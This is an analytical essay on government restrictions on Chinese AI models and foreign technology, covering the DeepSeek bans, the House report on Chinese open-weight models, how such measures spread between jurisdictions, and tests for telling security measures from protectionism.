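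Deployments of the model's weights need to be counted separately because app bans don't restrict them. In the autumn of 2026, more than a year after South Korea lifted its suspension of the DeepSeek app, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). The suspension was about privacy, so the attack doesn't show that it failed, but even a permanent suspension would not have kept the model from the attacker.

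That example comes from a report that the two committees' Republican chairmen published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, defining trivial use as less than $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

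Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the chairmen call them illustrative. The chairmen also state that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. That suggests wide interest, but it doesn't show what American companies run, because a download may be a hobbyist's experiment or a server fetching the same file again.

Airbnb said it used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to an April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). The Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July the two committees' chairmen acknowledged to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more room for customisation. It adds that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent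 independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

None of the three companies was under a ban, and the chairmen don't accuse them of breaking the law, at least in the part of the report that Bot Mutiny covers. Their behaviour therefore isn't evidence of whether officials obeyed the DeepSeek bans, but it does suggest that the bans and the publicity had little effect on private companies that wanted Chinese weights. A company that dropped Kaspersky could switch to an antivirus program that was about as good and often free, whereas one that drops Qwen may have to pay more or accept a weaker open model. The objection to storing data in China also doesn't apply to Airbnb, which runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States.

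### The chairmen's recommendations

The chairmen compare this to Huawei, where the government acted late and removal took years, but the comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told them that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. That is much faster than replacing equipment on rural cell towers. As the chairmen point out, finding the models is harder than replacing them, because a company can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name.

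The strictest of the 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists others, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for establishing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models and other components inside a product.

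The bar could also affect products it doesn't cover, since a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to drop Chinese models everywhere rather than maintain two versions of its product. For companies with no government customers, the American initiative probably matters more than the bar. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD told Smalley that businesses will always put a lower initial price ahead of security. If that is right, they will switch from Chinese models to an American one once it is cheap and good enough, whether or not there is a ban.

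The bill of materials would be useful even to opponents of the bar, because it would finally allow a proper count of products that contain Chinese models. If suppliers had to file these lists several months before a bar took effect, auditors could see which products contained such models at the start, which suppliers replaced them, and with what.

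## How measures spread between jurisdictions

A ban can influence other governments even if it hardly changes what companies deploy. Between 30 January and 6 February 2025, authorities in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea acted against DeepSeek. By July, the Czech cybersecurity agency was treating such measures as evidence that the risk was real. The strength of that evidence depends on how the earlier governments had reached their decisions.

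### The measures against DeepSeek and Kaspersky

Lists of countries that have "banned DeepSeek" usually mix privacy suspensions, which require the company to stop handling people's data, with device bans, which bar government staff from using the product.

| Date | Authority | Legal basis | Scope | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January to March 2025 | The US Navy, NASA and Commerce Department bureaus | Control over their own devices | Their staff | Security |
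| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 58 | DeepSeek's handling of data from people in Italy | Privacy |
| Early February 2025 | Taiwan's government | Rules from 2019 on products that endanger cybersecurity | Government departments | Security |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Direction under the federal security framework | Federal systems and devices | Security |
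| 6 February 2025 | South Korean ministries, including defence | Control over their own computers | Those ministries | Security and data collection |
| Mid-February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | Data protection law | New downloads nationwide, until late April | Privacy |
| By mid-February 2025 | Texas, New York and Virginia | Governors' executive powers | State devices | Security |
| 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Notice under the EU's Digital Services Act | Asks Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany | Privacy |
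| 9 July 2025 | Czech cybersecurity agency, then the government | Cyber Security Act, then a government decision | Important computer systems, then state administration | Security |
| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | FASCSA | Federal civilian agencies | Security |

The policy database Digital Policy Alert classifies the types of measure separately. It lists the Australian measure under "public procurement blacklisting" (*Department of Home Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek*) and the German one under "content moderation" (*Data Protection Commissioners issued notice to Apple and Google*). News reports are less accurate. Lim (2025), in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, dates Italy's block to 28 January, but the Italian authority sent its questions that day and issued the order two days later. Such errors matter when tracing which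 jurisdiction followed which.

On 6 May, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When the company didn't comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, in coordination with colleagues in three other German states. This was weaker than a ban, because the two companies had to review the notice but could leave the app up.

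The Czech national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* in 2025. The warning requires operators of important systems to rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments, but doesn't itself forbid anything. The government then banned DeepSeek's products from state administration because of the warning, according to AP's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns*.

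Measures against Kaspersky spread much more slowly.

| Date | Authority | Legal basis | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | US Department of Homeland Security | Binding operational directive | Federal civilian agencies |
| December 2017 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Advice | Departments with secret information |
| May 2018 | Dutch government | Cabinet decision | Central government |
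| March 2022 | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | Statutory warning | Everyone, not binding |
| October 2023 | Canadian government | Internal device policy | Government mobile devices |
| June 2024 | US Commerce Department | Executive Order 13873 | Sales to anyone in the United States |
| 21 February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Direction under the federal security framework | Federal systems and devices |

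The 2024 ban rests on an executive order about foreign technology in American supply chains, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*. The bureau's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* calls the ban "the first of its kind", and no other government in the table went as far.

Australia took more than seven years to follow the first American measure against Kaspersky, but only 15 days to act on DeepSeek. DeepSeek was probably easier to ban because hardly any office depended on a chatbot that was two weeks old, whereas antivirus software has to be replaced. Another reason is that governments had set up procedures for such bans in the meantime, often for TikTok. The Australian Department of Home Affairs lists one direction in 2023, on TikTok, then three in 2024 and four in 2025. The Kaspersky direction came 17 days after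 the one on DeepSeek, so it may have had more to do with the department getting used to its power than with any news about Kaspersky.

### Five explanations

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments "policy diffusion". In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Shipan and Volden studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and gave way to pressure from state governments. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect.

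A similar approach works for security measures, although the likely causes are a little different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared intelligence | Close intelligence partners act at about the same time and refer to information they can't publish |
| Copying another body's text | Unusual wording recurs, and the later body gives few findings of its own |
| A common legal trigger | Authorities under the same law act on the same grounds, and against other products that meet the same test |
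| Diplomatic pressure | Measures follow a request, mostly in countries that depend on whoever made it |
| Independent reaction to the same news | Measures cluster after the news but differ in form and grounds |

A measure can spread by more than one route. A ministry might read about DeepSeek in the newspaper, ask an allied agency what it knows, and borrow a definition from a third country.

### Reacting to the news

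The dates in early 2025 are most consistent with authorities reacting independently. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, its app topped Apple's chart on the 25th, and most of the first measures followed within about three weeks. Each authority used powers it already had, so the measures ranged from a privacy order to an email telling staff not to open a website. Eight days is very little time for a diplomatic campaign, but plenty for two intelligence agencies to exchange a report.

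Germany's warning about Kaspersky looks similar. It came less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which gave governments a new reason to distrust Russian software with deep access to their computers.

Governments that react independently can still rely on the same source. Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali learned from DeepSeek's own privacy policy that the company stores data in China. According to Bot Mutiny, the American order, issued almost 18 months later, also cites the privacy policy in its footnotes, along with a House committee report and NowSecure's test of the iOS app.

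### Shared intelligence

There is some direct evidence for shared intelligence. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, acted on advice from national security and intelligence agencies. NÚKIB goes further and says it used "unclassified and classified information obtained from domestic and foreign partners". One partner told it that DeepSeek's mobile app also sent data to servers in Russia run by a Chinese company, Zhejiang Taobao Network.

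If secret information had been decisive everywhere, though, Australia's closest partners should have acted at about the same time, because Australia shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. But the US order for civilian agencies came 535 days after Australia's direction. The slow FASCSA procedure explains part of that gap, and NASA and the Navy had blocked the chatbot by 6 February 2025. Still, the order would probably have come sooner if everybody in the alliance had seen an emergency.

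The American claims also became more cautious. In February 2025 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a member of the House intelligence committee, said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). In July 2026 DHS wrote only that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC". DHS may have had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish, but readers outside the government can't tell, and neither can foreign ministries that aren't among the trusted partners.

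### Copying

Within Australia, the states relied on the federal government. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* cites the federal determination as its background. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) is "aligned to" the federal direction, and Queensland replaced that policy within the month with a general list of restricted products. The WA Government (2025) lists the federal direction as a related document and gave its agencies until 19 February to report that they had complied. The Victorian Government presents its guideline as a response to the federal decision.

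It is sensible for Australian states to rely on the federal government's assessment. A state has no foreign intelligence service, and it would be odd for South Australia to redo that assessment. But in a count of governments, the Australian measures should count as one judgment, not five.

Copying between countries is harder to prove because drafters rarely name their models. The wording offers some clues.

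| Text | Products covered | Related companies | Condition for exempting a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Kaspersky directive, 2017 | "products, solutions, and services" | "predecessors, successors, parents, subsidiaries, or affiliates" | Not applicable |
| Victoria's DeepSeek guideline | "products, applications, solutions, websites and web services" | "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary, or affiliate companies" | "entire codebase is available for inspection" |
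| Czech DeepSeek warning, July 2025 | "products, applications, solutions, websites and web services" | "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliated companies" | "entire source code" is public and open to analysis |

The list of related companies is weak evidence of copying, since lawyers everywhere use such phrases. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2020) uses software to find matching passages in bills from American state legislatures, and it has the same difficulty because much of the overlap is boilerplate.

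The exemption is stronger evidence that the Czech and Victorian texts are connected. Both require an open codebase, which is a mistake because model weights aren't code, and two groups of drafters are unlikely to make the same strange mistake independently. The Czech drafters therefore probably worked from the Victorian text, or both groups worked from a third one, though no document confirms this inference.

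A jurisdiction can also borrow a definition without borrowing the judgment behind it. NÚKIB gives about seven pages of its own reasons, including an analysis of the Android app, which found that the app was poor at detecting whether someone had removed the phone's built-in restrictions. It also describes attacks on the Czech foreign ministry since 2022 by a group linked to Chinese intelligence, which no Australian text could have supplied. By contrast, Charles University's *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products* cites the Czech warning as its basis and repeats its definition and exemptions, so the university seems to have adopted the judgment as well.

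Governments also draw on their own earlier decisions. Foster's direction refers to the exposure of DeepSeek's data to "extrajudicial" directions, a term the Australian government had used in August 2018 when it kept Huawei out of 5G mobile networks. NÚKIB had issued warnings about Huawei and TikTok before it warned about DeepSeek. A government's own earlier decisions may predict how it treats the next Chinese product better than its neighbours' decisions do.

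### A common legal trigger

EU privacy authorities responded very differently to DeepSeek, even though the GDPR applies across the EU and DeepSeek's privacy policy was the same in every member state. Italy issued an order within two days of asking its first questions. Berlin sent its notice 148 days after Italy's order. According to the Reuters list in Insurance Journal, the Dutch authority announced an investigation and told people to be careful, and the French authority said it would ask questions.

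Italy and Berlin also relied on different articles. The Italian order cites the duty to keep data secure (Article 32), among others, while Berlin relied on Article 46(1), which requires safeguards for data transferred abroad. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an objection by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who argues that under EU guidelines a foreign company collecting data directly from European users isn't making a "transfer". If he is right, Berlin cited the wrong violation and the Italian grounds are safer. Christakis also thinks Berlin should have used a binding order that a court could review, because a notice leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult legal question. These objections gave other regulators reason to wait.

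So a shared law gave several authorities the power to act, but it didn't determine whether or how they used it.

The Dutch ban on civil servants using DeepSeek fits the trigger explanation better. According to Reuters, a government spokesperson attributed the ban to a policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme. Under such a policy, DeepSeek's country of origin is enough to justify a ban, and nobody has to study the product itself. The policy should also cover other Chinese chatbots, and it would be worth checking whether the Dutch government applies it to them.

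In September 2025, after its DeepSeek warning, the Czech agency NÚKIB issued a wider warning about technologies that transfer data to China or can be controlled from there. Bodies covered by the Cyber Security Act must take the threat into account, but the warning isn't a direct ban.

### Diplomatic pressure

In April 2026 the US State Department sent its diplomats a cable about Chinese AI companies. Collins reports in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that the department named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise concerns with their foreign counterparts. The cable was also meant to prepare for "potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government".

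The cable can't explain the measures of 2025, which came first. Its subject is different as well. The State Department objects that the companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, while Australia, Italy and the Czech Republic were worried about users' data. If the cable works, new measures should appear in countries that had shown little interest in DeepSeek, and their governments should mention distillation. None of the measures in the table above fits that description. (The only later one is American, and DHS's stated reasons concern data and security.)

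Gottheimer and Representative Darin LaHood applied similar pressure within the United States on 3 March 2025, when they wrote to governors urging them to ban DeepSeek from government devices (Freifeld, 2025, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*). Texas, New York and Virginia had already done so. *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (The Conference Board, 21 March 2025) also lists Tennessee but gives no date for its ban, so the letter could have influenced that state's decision.

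Private pressure in early 2025 remains possible, since officials don't usually make such conversations public. The campaign against Huawei is a more public example. In January 2020, Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks, despite heavy American lobbying. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's cybersecurity agency then concluded that it could no longer be confident in the security of future Huawei equipment, and in July the government ordered the company out of 5G by 2027. Lobbying alone hadn't been enough, but the chip restrictions gave British officials a technical reason of their own to exclude Huawei.

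That route is less promising against DeepSeek's existing models, since a shortage of chips at DeepSeek wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### OpenClaw warnings outside China

Warnings about the agent OpenClaw make it easier to trace how measures spread, because the bulletins are short and some name their sources. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) is the clearest example of one agency relaying another's warning. Dated 16 March, six days after CNCERT's advisory, it summarises that advisory and mentions that China had reportedly banned the agent in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Its source line links to an article in The Hacker News, a security news site. The Chinese warning therefore reached Thai readers through a news site, and ThaiCERT added no tests of its own.

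Other bodies weren't following China. The Belgian warning of 2 February came three days before the first Chinese one and 36 days before CNCERT's. The Western Australian bulletin appears to date from the day before CNCERT's advisory. The Belgian and Western Australian bodies were each responding to a specific published flaw that the developers had already fixed, while CNCERT was mostly worried about weak settings and excessive permissions.

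China's advice on OpenClaw seems to have spread without its restrictions on installing the agent. ThaiCERT reports the restrictions as news but tells readers to close the management port, isolate the agent and choose add-ons carefully. It doesn't tell them to remove the agent.

ThaiCERT relayed the Chinese advisory in March and an American listing of exploited flaws in August, so its choice of source did not follow any alliance either. Passing on a larger agency's warning is often the best use of a small team's time, provided the team checks the version numbers. ThaiCERT's source line is particularly useful because a reader who finds an error can trace it back.

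### Why ten governments may be weak evidence

NÚKIB's warning lists ten "countries and territories" that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025: Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and, as a single entry, some US states. Because these places differ in culture and geography, NÚKIB concludes that they were responding to "an objective identification and evaluation of the risk".

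Officials from different cultures can still base their decisions on the same privacy policy. The ten measures also don't all address the same risk. Italy's was a data protection order. According to Reuters, India's finance ministry had asked its staff to avoid AI tools in general, including ChatGPT, so its request wasn't a finding that DeepSeek was worse than its American rivals.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether governments investigate independently. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a product poses a serious risk. A government that investigates acts against 80% of risky products and 40% of harmless ones, perhaps because bans are easy to impose and popular. One government's action then doubles the odds that the product poses a serious risk, from 1:9 to 2:9.

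If five governments act after separate investigations, the odds double five times, to 32:9, and the probability rises to about 78%. If one investigates and four copy it, the odds double only once, to 2:9, or about 18%. Under the first set of thresholds used earlier to choose between measures, a warning needed a probability above 10% and a ban needed one above 40%. Five separate investigations would therefore justify a ban, while one investigation with four copies would justify only a warning.

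Real cases lie in between. The Czech agency used foreign information but also examined the app, so its measure should be given some weight, though less than a completely separate investigation.

Copying can also lead to more copying. In a 1992 paper on informational cascades, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that people who can see others' choices, but not their reasons, may sensibly ignore their own evidence and make the same choice. Anyone who does so adds no information, yet the next person sees one more example to follow. NÚKIB's warning could start to have this effect. In it, the agency predicted that other countries would "almost certain[ly]" act too, and a ministry elsewhere can now add the Czech Republic to the list, bringing the total to eleven.

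NÚKIB put more weight on DeepSeek's data collection, its poor security and Chinese law than on how many other governments had acted, and would probably have reached the same conclusion without that count. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek stores data in China, so it doesn't matter how many governments repeat it. It is less certain how likely the Chinese authorities are to use that data against a particular country. Good evidence of misuse from one government could settle that question, but ten governments reasoning from the privacy policy can't.

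### Governments that did not follow

Reuters' list, which runs to January 2026, records no French measure after the privacy authority's questions in January 2025. In Russia, by contrast, Putin told Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, to work with Chinese researchers on AI projects, according to one of the bank's executives. A government on good terms with Beijing has less reason to fear Chinese access to its data, and Russia may also have wanted help with AI.

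India's approach suggests another reason not to single out DeepSeek. A ministry worried about confidential documents in chatbots can restrict all chatbots without making a finding about any particular supplier. Western Australia made the opposite choice and said its position on DeepSeek did not extend to other AI products.

A country missing from one list may still have acted. Canada, Denmark and Norway, for example, are in NÚKIB's count but not on Reuters' list. Governments also rarely explain why they took no action on a product, so it is hard to tell whether they examined it and found the risk acceptable, already had a general rule that covered it, or never examined it.

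That missing information could change the conclusion. In the example above, a government that investigates leaves a risky product alone 20% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time, so each decision not to act divides the odds that the product is risky by three. If three governments besides the five that acted had investigated separately and decided not to act, the probability would fall from 78% to about 12%. A cybersecurity agency could therefore help other governments a good deal by also publishing when it examines a product and finds no reason to restrict it.

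## Telling security from protectionism

A ban on a foreign product can protect both users from a real danger and a domestic company from a competitor. Kaspersky's antivirus software had deep access to American computers, and its removal also sent customers to American rivals. Protectionism means restricting foreign products to benefit domestic companies, but an official with that motive would cite security too, so the stated reasons don't show which motive led to a ban. Officials may not separate the two motives themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst who describes a view in Washington that ties China's rise in AI to both market access and security.

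### Five tests

Outsiders can't observe a government's motives, but they can often check five things about a measure.

| Test | Result that suggests protectionism | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do domestic products with the same flaw get the same treatment? | Only the foreign product faces a measure | A government may reasonably fear a foreign state's access more than its own |
| Was a narrower remedy available? | The government ignored it | The narrower remedy may be too hard to enforce |
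| Is the evidence public? | The government makes only a general accusation | Real intelligence often has to stay secret |
| Who gains? | Domestic competitors | Almost any ban on a foreign product helps somebody at home |
| Does the measure move with trade talks? | It comes and goes around summits while the evidence stays the same | A government may reasonably weigh a small risk against other interests |

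Asking who gains is the weakest test on its own. Suppose a measure is equally likely to be protectionist or sincere, and domestic competitors gain from every protectionist measure and 80% of sincere ones. Learning that a competitor gains raises the probability that the measure is protectionist only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. The test is more useful when no domestic competitor gains. Australia and the Czech Republic have no large chatbot company to protect, so their bans on DeepSeek are unlikely to be protectionist, although either government could have wanted to please Washington.

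The test on trade talks is better at detecting bargaining than protectionism. A government that drops a measure to get a trade deal may even hurt the domestic companies the measure would have helped. But whether the motive is bargaining or protectionism, the government has based its decision on something other than the security evidence.

### The American advisory on distillation

In a joint advisory (AA26-251A) published on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is an ordinary technique, but object to companies doing it in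 bulk, against the American developers' terms of use, through resellers and pools of accounts meant to avoid detection. They allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

The American developers had already published some figures. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so the use of fraudulent accounts is stronger evidence than the number of exchanges.

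China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accuses the United States of double standards. The spokesperson also threatens "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

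The comparison with American companies is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others train on its outputs, while the big American developers forbid competitors from doing so. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a better comparison. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies, accusing them of illegally training on protected work, and the agencies have not issued a cybersecurity advisory on the plaintiffs' behalf.

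Some of the advisory's details also deserve caution. The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. SecureWorld reports that the advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek targeted in a campaign that fed R1 and V3. Those three came out between May and August 2025, months after R1 and the original V3, so they can only have contributed to later versions. There is separate evidence of earlier copying. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

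Even if every allegation is true, the advisory does little for users. The agencies recommend that American AI developers detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence. Users of DeepSeek's app don't learn from it whether their data is safe. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of the harm, "threatening U.S. technological leadership", which is mainly a concern about competition between countries.

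The best argument that distillation endangers users is that it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in an April memo that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That is plausible, and CAISI found DeepSeek's 2025 models easy to jailbreak. But weak guardrails are just as dangerous in a model whose developer copied nothing. A warning for users should therefore give the results of safety tests on a named version, wherever its training data came from.

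The advisory is best read as protecting American companies' property, which the agencies regard as a national security interest. That is a legitimate aim for the FBI, which investigates the theft of trade secrets. But another government shouldn't cite the advisory as evidence that Chinese models endanger their users.

The advisory restricts no product, so it does fairly well on the test of narrower remedies. But the agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, and SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

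The agencies also did not hold it back for diplomatic reasons, even though President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were due to hold talks later that month (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

### The withdrawn list of military companies

The Pentagon was more careful with a measure that has legal consequences. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires it to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. A new version appeared on 13 February 2026 and was withdrawn the same day. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and dropped two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. The only official explanation, quoted in *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List*, was that an agency had sent a letter asking for the withdrawal.

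Trump was expected in Beijing that April. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that the administration had also shelved bans on China Telecom's American operations and on the sale of TP-Link's routers, as well as restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centres. A former Trump official told Reuters that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty", according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026).

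The summit took place in May, and the Pentagon published the list on 8 June, 115 days after withdrawing it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) calls the two versions substantially similar, except that the June version kept CXMT and YMTC on the list. The June version also included Alibaba and Baidu, although both had rejected the designation in February.

Nothing public suggests that Alibaba's links to the Chinese military changed in those 115 days, so the summit probably explains the delay. Craig Singleton of FDD similarly says the administration used the weeks after the summit "to sequence pressure" (Ynetnews, *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*, 2026). The delay had little legal effect, though, because the list was back three weeks before the ban on new Pentagon contracts with listed companies began on 30 June 2026.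 A ban on contracts that include their products follows on 30 June 2027, with an exception for components.

This is better evidence of bargaining than of protectionism, because dropping CXMT and YMTC, as the February version did, would have helped two competitors of the American chipmaker Micron.

American controls on chip exports have also changed with diplomacy. The United States introduced them in 2022 on security grounds. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for these sales for months. An American company's commercial interest therefore helped to weaken a security measure.

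### Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

The regulator's evidence was indirect, and its statement described no test of an H20. According to the translation in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and positioning functions, and that unnamed American experts considered such technology "mature". The lawmakers' bill was real and gave some reason for worry, but a proposal to add tracking to chips doesn't show that the H20 already had it. If anything, it suggests that existing chips did not.

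Summoning Nvidia and requesting documents was a mild remedy, and a sensible one if the regulator was unsure. The timing is more suspicious, because the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). China could have been using the summons to steer buyers towards domestic chips just as the H20 became available again. But the regulator also had more reason to examine the chip once Chinese companies could buy it.

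The measure that followed is easier to judge. By November, China had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. TechInformed reports that officials would review more advanced projects case by case, and names Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads as domestic suppliers. State funding for AI data centres had exceeded $100 billion since 2021, so the rule gave these companies access to a large market.

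A backdoor is as dangerous in a data centre that is 80% complete as in one that is 20% complete, so the threshold reflects the cost of replacing the chips rather than the risk. Any sensible government considers cost, but the rule also covers AMD and Intel, which the regulator's statement about the H20 did not mention. Industrial policy probably explains the rule better than fear of a backdoor does, although avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off is also a security reason.

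### American and Israeli security software

In January 2026, news agencies reported that China had told companies to stop using security software from American and Israeli suppliers. *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026) describes a directive that gave companies until mid-2026 to find these products and replace them with domestic ones. In it, China accused the suppliers of links to intelligence agencies and warned that the software could send sensitive data abroad, but gave no evidence.

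Foreign security software poses a real risk. The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* explains that security companies often employ former intelligence officers and that their programs have broad access to corporate networks. The United States made much the same argument about Kaspersky. Anyone who thinks that argument justified the American ban should accept that it has some force when China applies it to Palo Alto Networks.

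But the choice of companies suggests that nobody examined the products closely. Lee names 16 suppliers, and four of them (Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty) said they don't sell in China. Excluding a company without Chinese customers removes no risk there and gives Chinese competitors such as 360 Security Technology and Neusoft no new business, so protectionism can't easily explain those four names. Retaliation might explain them, since several of the 16 have published reports on Chinese hacking, including Palo Alto in September 2025 and Check Point that December.

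The link to trade talks is also weakened by the fact that at least part of China's campaign was under way before the new American rules on chip sales of 13 January. SC Media presents the ban, which came days after those rules, as a response to them. But Lee reports that a Chinese securities regulator's notice about Palo Alto is dated 19 December, 25 days before the rules. China may still have timed the wider campaign to respond to the United States.

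China could also have chosen a narrower remedy, such as limiting the ban to banks and critical infrastructure or requiring suppliers to keep all data inside the customer's network. The data requirement would not have stopped a malicious update, so a government that seriously feared sabotage would have had reason to reject it.

### When the country of origin is the risk

The best argument for treating foreign products differently is that states have legal power over their companies. A supplier that runs a service can read its users' data, and one that issues updates can change what a program does. Its government may be able to secretly order it to do either. The supplier can't credibly promise to refuse, and testing today's version reveals little about next month's update. Two products with identical code can therefore pose different risks, so exempting a domestic product with the same flaw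 isn't always hypocritical.

China has mostly avoided this argument in its replies to the DHS order against DeepSeek. On 20 October 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, asked Washington to revoke it and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

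The ministry also cited China's Cybersecurity Law as protection for users' data. But that law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies, which is close to what worried DHS. The ministry added that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever they operate, although DeepSeek had told the Italian authority that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

American companies are also subject to secret government demands. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance law. But American companies can contest such demands before independent courts, and some have done so publicly, while Chinese companies have much less room to refuse. The risk to a foreign government also depends on its relationship with the company's home country. Australia has far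 less reason to fear American espionage than Chinese espionage, and the opposite is true for Russia.

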